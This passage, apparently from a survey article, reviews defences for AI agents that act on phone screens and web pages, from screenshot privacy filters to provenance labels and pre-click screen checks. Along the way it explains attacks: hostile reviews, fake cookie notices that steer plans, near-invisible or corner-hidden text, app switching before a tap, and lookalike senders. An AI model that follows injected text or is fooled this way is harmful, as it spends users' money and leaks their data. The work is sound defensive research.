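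In a demonstration on Outlook's web calendar and the travel site Expedia, the agent could search for flights after the user granted read access to them. Pop-ups for car hire stayed hidden. To book a flight, the agent needed a further permission for that specific flight. The same permissions governed an agent that used function calls instead of web pages.

A configuration file for the grocery shop could treat customer reviews as a separate resource. The assistant would then see the coffee's name and price but not the hostile review, unless the user allowed it to read reviews.

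Parts of a page that the configuration file does not mention stay visible to the agent, so if the shop added a section for customer questions, the agent could read it until someone updated the file. Sharma and Grossman wrote their Outlook file without Microsoft's help, but such files can stop working when a site changes its layout, which they consider the system's main practical limitation. A website's developers could label their own pages instead, much as objects carry their own labels in world-driven access control.

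Even with an accurate file, an agent can infer information it isn't permitted to see. If this week's calendar marks a meeting as "weekly", an agent with no access to next week can still infer that the meeting will take place. The solid boxes suit an agent that works from a picture of the page, but for an agent that reads the page's underlying text, AC4A would have to remove the text as well. The evidence for AC4A consists of demonstrations on a simple game and the flight booking, so there are no figures for how often it blocks too much or too little.

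### How much a screenshot gives away

Most phone apps have no configuration file of this kind, and most phone agents send whole screenshots to a model on a remote server. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) measures what that model, or anyone with access to its stored data, could learn about the user.

The team invented 50 people, each with 25 private attributes such as occupation, health and income. They then recorded an agent performing everyday tasks in 16 Android apps and placed traces of these people's lives in the screenshots. The 320 recordings averaged 11.4 screenshots each and contained 2,960 pieces of private information in total. Some were explicit, such as a phone number, while others were only clues, such as an advert or the icon of a particular app.

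GPT-5-mini identified the most private information of the five models tested: 82.5% in the paper's headline result, though another part of the paper gives 74.7%. When asked to build a profile of the user, it got 69.5% of the attributes right, and 59.1% of those it had to infer from clues. The more capable models tested generally did better, so newer models may well infer more.

People are poor judges of this risk. In a study with 16 participants, the models correctly inferred 32% of the attributes that people had rated as unlikely or uncertain to leak. A filter that relies on users to flag sensitive content would miss much of it.

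Cen and colleagues also tested three filters. The simplest masked sensitive regions without separating the screen into elements. The other two used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to divide the screen into buttons, images and text, then pixelated the sensitive ones. One of these also checked whether the task needed an element and, if so, left it unchanged. The last column of the table shows the relative fall in how often four phone agents chose the expected action.

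| Filter | Profile attributes GPT-5-mini got right | Fall in expected actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Masks sensitive regions coarsely | 57.9% | 27–34% |
| Pixelates all sensitive elements | 45.1% | 15–20% |
| Pixelates sensitive elements the task does not need | 47.2% | 6–10% |

Checking relevance made the agent much more useful with only a small loss of privacy. The paper's abstract overstates the result by pairing a profiling reduction of up to 58% with a performance loss of about 8%, which come from different filters. The 58% reduction came from pixelating all sensitive elements, and only with the weakest model. The relevance check produced the 8% loss, and its largest reduction in profiling was 46.6%.

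Small losses per action can also add up over a task. AutoGLM-Phone-9B lost the least, choosing the expected action 88.4% of the time, down from 94.3%. If its errors were independent, its chance of choosing ten expected actions in a row would drop from about 56% to 29%. This probably overstates the damage, since real agents can recover from some mistakes, but the study used fixed recordings and did not measure how many tasks agents could complete.

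### Releasing only what the task needs

In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter while an agent was working. CAPED is designed to run on the phone and remove private content from screenshots before they leave the device. A small local model first turns the user's request into a list of items the agent needs, each with an app, a subject and a type. For "send a beach photo to Bob", the list might contain Bob as a person in the messaging app and the beach photo as an item in the gallery.

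CAPED then handles each screenshot in four steps:

1. It identifies the app and sets a default. Settings screens are fully visible, galleries have their images masked, and message lists have both text and images masked.
2. It divides the screen into pieces of text, icons and images.
3. It reveals a masked piece if the task needs it. For text, it looks for the subject's name or a related meaning. For an image, it asks a vision model whether the subject is there.
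4. It replaces names in the visible text with numbered placeholders, which also appear in the version of the task sent to the remote model.

To measure leakage, the team planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks. A separate model then examined the screenshots for facts that the task did not require. Each fact i has a weight w_i from 1 to 3, with health, financial and legal facts weighted highest, and λ_i is 1 if the fact leaked and 0 if it did not. The leakage score is

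Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i,

so 0 means that nothing leaked and 1 means that everything did. The team averaged this score over fully successful runs only. Otherwise, a filter could score well by hiding so much that the agent never reached a private screen.

| Protection | Tasks fully completed, of 28 | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.766 |
| Replaces names and other text only | 24 | 0.752 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |
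| CAPED without checks on individual elements | 21 | 0.124 |
| CAPED without the list of task needs | 9 | 0.028 |

Replacing text barely helped, because faces, photos and shopping recommendations remained visible. Without the list of task needs, CAPED leaked almost nothing, but the agent could rarely finish its task.

The improvement was smaller in real apps. CAPED reduced the score from 1.000 to 0.217 in the team's own mock apps, but only from 0.433 to 0.347 in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, and the real-app result is based on just nine tasks.

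CAPED reduced performance more clearly on a broader set of ordinary tasks. On AndroidWorld, a standard test for phone agents, the agent completed 77 of 116 tasks without CAPED (66.4%) and 64 with it (55.2%). With CAPED, it failed 19 tasks that it had completed without the filter and completed six that it had previously failed. Shen and colleagues attributed seven of the 19 failures to CAPED and six to faults in the test environment or app. The other six tasks could succeed under different conditions. Masking a necessary button was seldom the main cause of failure. More often, the agent acted differently because the screenshot had been altered, or it ran out of steps.

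The filter also added about 2.3 seconds to each step in a test where it ran on a computer instead of a phone. This delay widens the observation-to-action gap, which helps attacks such as action rebinding.

### When the filter misjudges relevance

CAPED works best when the user names a specific person or object. A request such as "reorder last week's groceries" names no product, so CAPED would treat it as open-ended and reveal more of the grocery app's content. Such requests were a major source of the remaining leakage. References to time or memory, such as "the beach photo from last weekend", are also difficult, because a vision model cannot tell a photo's date from the image alone.

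A filter can also hide what the agent is looking for. In one Google Photos task, CAPED masked the thumbnails the agent needed to find a receipt. To address this, CAPED asks the user whether to reveal a masked item when the agent tries to tap it. The agent rarely triggered this feature in the tests, and the software approved the requests automatically, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works with real users.

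When its filter doesn't recognise a screen, CAPED treats the screen as public. This helps the agent finish its task but could expose everything in an unfamiliar health app. A stricter default would protect such apps but would mean more masking and more questions for the user.

Some screens can't be separated cleanly into relevant and irrelevant parts. An agent needs file names to find the right document, but a file name can reveal an illness or an immigration case. CAPED also evaluates each screenshot separately, so it does not account for details that seem harmless alone but identify someone when combined.

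An attacker could try to mislead the filter too. The filter that Cen and colleagues tested uses a model to judge whether each element is relevant, and that model reads the same screen as the agent, so an attacker could write in a review that the review is essential to the purchase. CAPED is less exposed because it takes the list of needs from the user's words alone and applies fixed rules to it, but some of its checks still examine content that strangers wrote. Chrome's gate can avoid web content altogether because it judges whole sites rather than the text on them. Neither phone study included hostile content, so their results measure privacy and do not show whether such filters would stop prompt injection.

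### Removing text that people cannot see

Text that is invisible to the user is easier to filter out, because a filter needs no information about the task to look for it. Zhang and colleagues hid text by making it almost transparent or by placing it behind the display's rounded corners, and a screenshot filter could address both methods.

When an app draws text with opacity α, the resulting brightness is

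p = (1 − α)b + αt,

where b is the brightness of the background and t that of the text. Screens usually measure brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Black text at 2% opacity on a white background has a brightness of about 250, only five levels below its surroundings.

Contrast enhancement stretches such small differences until they are obvious. If a filter maps the range from 250 to 255 onto the full scale, the faint text becomes black on white. The filter can then run text recognition on both the enhanced copy and a copy with small differences smoothed away. The user probably could not see words that appear only in the enhanced copy, so the filter can erase them or stop the agent. Only the filter should receive the enhanced copy, because it would make the hidden instruction easier for the agent to read.

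If the threshold is too low, an attacker can use text with slightly more contrast that a busy user would still overlook. If it is too high, the filter may remove watermarks, or greyed-out buttons that can tell the agent an option is unavailable. The filter has to compare colours as well as brightness, since Zhang and colleagues describe text that differs from its background mainly in colour.

Rounded corners need only geometry. Suppose the corner of the display is part of a circle with radius R. The circle's centre is then R pixels from the top of the screenshot and R pixels from its side. At a distance y below the top edge, the curve is x pixels from the side, where

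(R − x)² + (R − y)² = R².

Solving for x gives the width of the hidden strip:

x = R − √(R² − (R − y)²).

For R = 132 and y = 12, this is 132 − √(17,424 − 14,400), or about 77 pixels, close to the 78 that Zhang and colleagues reported for a Pixel 4. The strip narrows quickly further down, to about 46 pixels at y = 32.

A filter can apply this formula to each row and black out everything outside the curve. This should barely reduce task success, because the user cannot see those pixels either and developers have little reason to put controls there. The filter needs the correct radius for each phone model and the shape of any camera cutout. It should run before the screenshot reaches shared storage, where another app could add the text back. Masking the image does not affect the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads both would still receive instructions hidden in a button's label.

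## Letting what the agent has read decide what it may do

A filter that looks for hidden text won't catch the hostile coffee review, because the shop displays it openly. A different defence is to let the assistant read the review and then remove some of its permissions. The assistant could fill the basket and pay while it had seen only the user's request, but after reading a stranger's text it would have to ask the user first.

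### Older rules for secrecy and trust

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised rules of this kind in a mathematical model of computers that hold documents at several levels of secrecy. In their model, a program may not read documents above its own level or write to documents below that level. Without the second rule, a program that had read a secret could copy it into a public file, by mistake or because someone had planted malicious code in the program.

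Kenneth Biba's 1977 report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* applied similar reasoning to trust. Biba's strict policy forbids a trusted program to read less trusted data at all. His low-water-mark policy lets the program read anything, but its own trust level then falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

i(s) ← min(i(s), i(o)),

where i(s) is the level of the program and i(o) that of the object it reads. A program cannot change anything above its own level, so reading an untrusted file costs it the ability to alter a trusted one. Its level never rises again, and a program that reads widely ends up able to change very little.

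*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (David Brewer and Michael Nash, 1989) sets out access rules for financial firms whose clients compete. An analyst may start with any company's files. After reading one bank's files, the analyst may not read a rival bank's, but may still read an oil company's. Another rule restricts writing, to stop the analyst from passing a client's information to a rival's adviser through a file they can both access.

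Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet came closest to the agent's problem in *Access Control Based on Execution History* (2003). Systems such as Java decided what code could do by looking at the chain of functions then running. A function that had finished no longer counted, even if its result was still in use. An untrusted plug-in could therefore return the name of a password file, and the trusted program that had called it might delete that file, taking it for a temporary one. Abadi and Fournet instead reduced the program's current rights each time new code ran:

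R_current ← R_current ∩ R_new code.

Trusted code could explicitly restore rights, for instance after checking what the plug-in had returned.

### The label rule and the grocery order

For an agent, the equivalent of running untrusted code is reading untrusted text. FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, attaches a provenance label to each piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted and who may receive it. A model's answer may depend on anything in its context, so the system gives the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. For inputs x₁ to xₙ:

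trusted(context) = trusted(x₁) and … and trusted(xₙ)

readers(context) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

One untrusted input makes the whole context untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy. Each private input can only shorten the list of permitted recipients.

The system then checks each proposed action against the label. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted context. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a tool to send data if either the context is trusted or every recipient is on the permitted list.

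In the grocery example, the user's request is trusted and not secret. The home address is also trusted, but only the user, the shop and the courier may receive it. Anyone may read the coffee review, but it is untrusted. Once the assistant has read the address and the review, its context is untrusted, and only those three recipients may receive it. Suppose the phone asks the user about an action that fails only the trust test, and refuses one that would also send data to anyone else.

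| Action | After reading the address | After reading the address and the review |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll down the page | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send the address to the courier | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the basket or the delivery notes | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Pay the shop | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Send the address to a friend | Allowed | Blocked |

The last row changes because, once the assistant has opened the review, a stranger's text might have supplied the "friend's" number. Before that, only trusted information could have prompted the assistant to send the address, so the system treats the message as intended.

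This process does not depend on detecting that the review is hostile. An honest review would have the same effect, which is both the rule's strength and its main drawback. Li and colleagues argue that traditional information-flow rules handle implicit meaning poorly, but an attacker cannot use persuasive wording to get around a rule that ignores meaning.

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets also limit where data can go, but the limits depend on which sites are chosen for the task, whereas labels change with what the agent has read.

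### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published a much coarser version, the *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or some other reliable check.

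A developer can apply this rule before the agent runs, without labelling any data, but the rule is imprecise. The grocery assistant has all three properties as soon as it can open a review, so the rule requires supervision even in a session where the assistant never opens one.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage, such as deleting files or ordering the wrong goods, even without access to private data. Meta presented the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which would have to limit that damage separately.

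Another objection is that the rule excludes most useful assistants, since ordinary errands combine all three properties. Meta answers in part that an agent can change configuration during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files. This is a simple form of history-based access control.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

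With the label rule alone, an agent soon loses the permissions it needs, because most tasks involve reading something a stranger wrote. The usual remedy, which Willison described in 2023, is to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model thus follows Biba's strict policy and keeps its trust level.

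CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the entire plan in advance:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a complete program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calling each tool in turn.
3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer under a variable name, and the privileged model does not see it.
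4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before a tool uses it.

This guarantees that nothing in the review can add a step to the program, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity. The review can still affect the values that the steps use, so CaMeL also tracks data. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

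A fixed plan suits "email last week's receipt to my accountant" much better than "do everything on my to-do list". The steps of the second request depend on the list, which the privileged model can't see when it writes the program.

### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to results. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with that of the context. It passes fields that would not change the context's label straight to the planning model. It stores the others in memory and shows the model only a variable name for each. An email might therefore appear with its date visible but its subject and body hidden.

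The planner can use a hidden value in three ways. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, for example to forward an email. It can query an isolated model, which reads the value and stores its answer in a new variable. Or it can inspect the variable itself, but then the context takes on the variable's label and the planner may lose permissions.

The question can restrict the form of the answer. For example, the grocery assistant needs only a yes or no to learn whether a substitute coffee is decaffeinated. That answer still comes from untrusted text, but it cannot contain an instruction, so a policy could let the assistant rely on it when adding the coffee to the basket. Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not test it, because few AgentDojo tasks needed restricted answers.

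They tested FIDES on 97 user tasks, which they combined with AgentDojo's planted instructions to measure attacks. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that they inspected by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The task columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
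|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies switched off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows how far labels spread. Success on the Slack messaging tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%, although the planner and model were the same. Travel tasks avoided this drop because many of their tools may run in an untrusted context. Hiding text recovered part of the loss on the other tasks but lowered success on travel tasks, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's success rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining failures were intended, since many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which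 the policy forbids.

The zero successful attacks in the last row are good evidence that the enforcement works, but they do not test the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. In a real deployment, developers would not have a list of the fields that attackers will use.

FIDES stops an agent from directly copying a secret to someone not allowed to see it, but even with better labels, an observer could still infer private information from the agent's choices. If the assistant contacts a pharmacy only when a private note mentions an illness, anyone who sees the contact can infer the illness. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against such leaks too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read something private.

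A trusted context does not ensure a good decision. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw the transaction amounts but did not read the hidden descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the choice. A hostile email can also make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the planner then forwards as if it were genuine.

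### Approving an action or approving the data

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, argue that such comparisons make labels look more expensive than they are. The unprotected agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone. Many real products ask the user before each consequential action, and labels can show which of those questions are unnecessary. The team therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

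TCR@k = (tasks completed with no more than k approvals) / (all tasks).

The agent PRUDENTIA adds three things to FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid plans that would violate the policies. It must justify revealing a hidden value before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse data, which means declaring untrusted text trustworthy.

With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals, an agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks. The figure was 35.5% with labels, 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across its completed tasks and FIDES needed 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

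Endorsement saves the most effort when one text leads to many actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But if the grocery user endorsed the coffee review after a quick glance, the assistant could change the basket, write in the delivery notes and pay without asking again. Approving each action would take longer but would show the user the gift pack and the phone number. The experiments counted the approvals an agent would need, on the assumption that the user would grant them when there was no attack. They did not test how well people judge such requests, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work.

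### One screenshot, many sources

AgentDojo's tools return separate fields that a system can label individually, but a screenshot has no fields. If one label has to cover the whole image, a single visible review makes everything on the screen untrusted.

Hiding user-written text in the accessibility tree is a partial solution. On copies of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA replaced this text with variables and left the buttons visible. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. But the tasks were to upvote a post or add a comment, so the agent never had to understand what anyone had written.

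*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. The planner never receives the screenshots. It writes a program with branches for the situations that might arise, and a quarantined vision model processes the screen and returns descriptions and coordinates. These plans average 213 lines of code and 40 branches, roughly half of which are fallbacks that a given run never uses. An average AgentDojo plan has 52 lines and about four branches.

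The paper's headline result is that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. For that figure, the agent had five attempts at each task, and the task counted as done if any attempt worked. With one attempt, it completed 28% of the same 109 tasks. The team also left out CaMeL's data policies, arguing that a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

An attacker can exploit that omission without adding a step to the plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most web plans include a branch for closing a cookie notice. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the vision model identified it as real. The program then followed its cookie branch and clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code detected the attack in one type of advert but not in another.

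Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found a simpler weakness in the same system. In their test, the program was meant to upvote a particular post, but planted content made the vision model return the position of a different post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs, even though the program ran exactly as written.

Their own system, Secure-CUA, writes a short program for each action instead of one for the whole task. It first covers the untrusted parts of the page with placeholders. The planner sees the covered page and writes a program that specifies what to ask about the hidden parts and how to use the answers. Only then does an isolated model read the hidden text. A separate model locates the button on the covered page, so a misleading advert cannot redirect the click. If o_T is the trusted part of the screen and o_U the untrusted part,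 the next action is

a = f_act(o_T, f_end(o_U)).

The function f_end extracts specific information from the untrusted part, o_U, and f_act determines what that information may change. The planner fixes both functions before o_U is read. For the grocery order, the program might go back if the page describes the coffee as decaffeinated and otherwise press "Add to basket". A false review could make the assistant take the wrong one of these two actions, but it could not make the assistant choose the gift pack.

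Letting the agent see the page before each step makes it much more useful. Over 6,000 runs on shopping, forum and software-project sites, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the adapted CaMeL. Results varied widely, from a gain of 20.4 percentage points with Gemini 3.8 Flash on a shop's administration pages to a loss of 13.4 points in one setting with Claude Opus 5. Tasks took about three times as long as without protection. None of these runs included attackers, because the team relies on a proof for security. The proof assumes that the trust labels are correct, and the team wrote the labelling rules for the four sites by hand.

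### Checking a value before trusting it

Secure-CUA lets untrusted text fill a field when the program allows it. This is harmless when the text is a review being copied into a product description, but riskier when it supplies an address or the name of a program to install. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built attacks that replace a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as a link to a malicious copy of a software repository. Restricting the type of an answer does not prevent these attacks, and Seip and colleagues note that even one false yes-or-no answer can steer a plan.

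SA-CUA requires independent evidence before the planner may read such a value or use it in a consequential action. One component uses only trusted sources to work out the expected value, or a set of acceptable values, without seeing the candidate value. A fixed comparison then checks whether the candidate matches. An attacker can make this check fail but cannot use persuasive text to get a different value accepted. In the grocery example, the system might compare a product number from a review with the shop's own catalogue.

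SA-CUA also creates its labels automatically. It starts with the screen contents covered and uncovers an element only if nobody except the site's operator can change what it displays. A model proposes the rules for what to uncover from an accessibility tree with the text removed, so the text on a web page cannot influence them. On 160 screens that the team had labelled by hand, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible. An earlier method, which tries to identify and cover untrusted content, left 37% to 44% of such text visible on the web pages. However, SA-CUA also covered 56% to 77% of the trusted elements on those pages, depending on the model that proposed the rules.

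The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs, and the other figures are average completion rates.

| Measure | Unprotected | Adapted CaMeL | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mixed into the task's instructions | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed despite those attacks | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks that swap a value | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
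| Tasks completed despite swapped values | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Web tasks completed without an attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |
| Desktop tasks completed without an attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |

SA-CUA loses little of the unprotected agent's success on the attack tasks, which the team designed its checks around, but nearly half of it on ordinary web tasks. Many of those ordinary tasks depend on information that no independent source can confirm. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition only the seller's description mentions. Choosing coffee by its reviews has the same problem, because no trusted source can confirm a customer's opinion of the taste.

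The system guards only against manipulation and does not stop the agent from posting private information in public. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

A strong model may need less of this help. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks against Claude models with the provider's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two. Ten fixed attacks cannot show how Opus 5 would fare against an attacker who kept adjusting the text until it worked, which is the case the architectural guarantees address. They do suggest that SA-CUA's main drawback for users of the best models would be failed tasks, and that these users would rarely notice its benefit.

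### AgentKernel and labels that outlast a task

An agent with long-term memory can carry untrusted text from one task to another. Suppose the grocery assistant saves "prefers the large gift pack" after reading the hostile review. Next week, that line could look like the user's own preference.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer that keeps labels attached to memories. Like Aura, it gives agents signed identity cards and routes their interactions through a trusted kernel. The kernel tags incoming content with its origin, the time, any warnings from filters and one of five trust levels, which range from system messages down to content that filters have flagged. The tags stay with the content when the agent stores it and when the agent later proposes an action.

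The proposal differs from FIDES mainly in labeling each memory separately. A conversation might contain a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted and public). Under the ordinary label rule, everything the agent remembers from that conversation would be both untrusted and secret. AgentKernel would divide the conversation into segments by source and work out which segments support each memory. It would then look for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the memory, within a set tolerance. The user's preference could stay trusted and public because it does not depend on the email or the web page.

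This could greatly reduce the spread of labels, but it is less certain to be safe. The ordinary rule is safe because it assumes that every input influenced the result, whereas AgentKernel has to determine which inputs did. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that makes it harder to tell sources apart and so gets a label that is too permissive. As a backstop, the operating system would restrict the files and network addresses each tool can reach. That would not protect the grocery order, since the assistant needs to reach the shop.

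No results yet show how often such mistakes would happen. The paper describes an architecture and argues for its security properties, but gives no figures for attack rates, task success or delays. According to the paper, thorough testing is still pending, including tests of whether the search for labels remains practical with millions of memories.

### When the label is wrong

Every system described here can fail if an attacker obtains a trusted label, even if the system enforces its rule perfectly. In both attacks that fooled Claude Sonnet 5, an email came from an address resembling a colleague's, and the model sent a confidential sales report to the impostor. Costa and colleagues suggest that a mail server's authentication could justify trusting a sender's address. Authentication shows that a message came from the domain it names, but an attacker who owns a lookalike domain can pass that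 test. SA-CUA instead compares the address with the user's contact book, which works for known colleagues but not for new ones.

Some sources are both useful and open to manipulation. Anyone can publish on GitHub, but SA-CUA still treats it as a reference for checking software because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. Tool descriptions are another example. FIDES and PRUDENTIA trust them, so neither would stop the attack in the AgentBound tests in which a time server's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers.

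Labels taken from a page's structure can also be wrong. Seip and colleagues note that a web page can attach an element to a different parent in the accessibility tree, so a rule that marks one part of the page as trusted also covers content from elsewhere. The forged login screens that deceived phone agents raise the same problem for whole apps, since a label based on appearance would match both the copy and the original. A signing certificate distinguishes the real app from the copy, but only the shop can reliably identify which sentences on its coffee page came from a customer.

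## Confirming the target at the moment of action

Provenance labels can help decide whether the grocery assistant may press "Pay", but a permitted tap can still hit the wrong button in the wrong app if the screen has changed since the last screenshot. Another check is therefore needed between the agent's decision and its action, to confirm that the item about to receive the input is the one the agent meant, in the app it saw.

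The same problem occurs with files. A program checks that a user may open a file, but before the program opens it by name, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. One remedy is to open the file once and do everything else through the resulting handle, which keeps referring to the same file even if the name later points to another.

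Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, apply this idea to browser agents. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u its state when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second condition matters because most changes to a page are harmless. A screen position has no lasting link to the button that was there, just as a file name has no lasting link to a particular file. The definition also covers changes in values, such as a price that rises while the "Buy" button stays in place.

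### Checking which app is in front

The simplest check uses only the name of the foreground app. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent compare the foreground app before and after each action, and take a new screenshot if it has changed unexpectedly.

A comparison made after the tap is too late to prevent a purchase, but it can stop the agent from continuing in the wrong app. A comparison just before the tap would catch most action rebinding, which works by bringing another app forward. It would still miss changes within one app, such as an advert that pushes a button down the page, and it can miss an overlay, which covers the real app without replacing it as the foreground app.

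### Taking a second screenshot

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, describes a stronger check for desktop computers. Just before each click, the software captures the screen again and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a 160-pixel square around the click point with the same square in the first screenshot, and cancels the click if their similarity falls below 0.92, where 1 means identical.
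2. It compares the rest of the screen, and cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
3. It compares the lists of open windows, and cancels if a new window has a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title.

Xu tested this check against a malicious program running on the same desktop. In one attack, a hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button one second after the agent's screenshot. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the false window in all 45 trials. The check stopped all 45 of these attacks, as well as all 135 attacks that used pop-ups of various sizes.

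The total of 180 blocked attacks somewhat overstates the check's benefit. Without the check, only the full-screen pop-up captured any clicks, in 30 of 45 trials. The two smaller kinds of pop-up account for 90 of the 180 blocked attacks.

The check added less than 0.1 seconds per action and made no false stops in 30 trials without an attacker. Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false-stop rate of nearly 10%. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, 0.2% of the pixels is about 4,100, or a square 64 pixels wide. A rotating advert could therefore cause the check to stop a click on an unrelated button.

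Xu's third attack placed a completely transparent layer over a web page after the first screenshot. The two screenshots looked the same, so the check missed the attack in 44 of 45 trials. An unrelated browser flicker triggered the one detection.

### Watching for changes while the agent decides

Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure instead of its appearance. When the agent observes a page, their software attaches two observers built into browsers. One records changes to elements, their attributes and their text, and the other records changes in element size. Just before the agent acts, the software reads these records. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user.

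The team tested the monitor on nine purpose-built pages and five real sites, including eBay and Amazon. The cases involved moving layouts, changing values and expiring items such as one-time passwords. Without protection, OpenAI's sample browser agent failed all 14 cases, and a warning in its prompt made no measurable difference. With the monitor, the agent had no failures in ten runs of each case, and the monitor added less than 0.05 seconds of delay per cycle.

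These results show that the monitor cancelled unsafe actions but do not show that the agent completed its tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates such as advert refreshes would cause unnecessary pauses, but they do not measure how often. They also ignore some cosmetic changes to reduce noise. Neither paper tests whether this monitor would catch Xu's transparent layer.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) describes NightWatch, a system meant to distinguish screen changes that matter from those that don't. It uses a small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, trained to follow the screen continuously and answer fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared and whether the element the agent is about to use is still present and uncovered. Simple thresholds then determine whether to interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel the pending action or take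 a new screenshot.

On 49 web tasks with changing pages, NightWatch raised a large agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 desktop tasks, success was about the same with and without it (68.0% and 66.3%), but the time spent on everything except reasoning fell by 33%. These tests measured reliability and speed without attackers. An attacker could also try to fool a model that judges which changes matter, which is harder to do with a fixed comparison of pixels.

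When software detects a change, it could update the target's position and let the action proceed instead of cancelling it, if it can still recognise the intended target. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds tested, clicks based on the first observation always missed, while clicks based on the latest one always hit, even though the response time was identical.

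### Why a gap remains

Without a final check, action rebinding works if the other app comes forward at any time between the observation T_o and the action T_a. A check at time T_v narrows this to

T_v < T_trans < T_a,

where T_trans is the time of the switch. Jiang and colleagues measured a remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. Reading the records and sending the click are separate commands, and the page keeps running between them. A second check would have the same problem, since it would also have to finish before the click.

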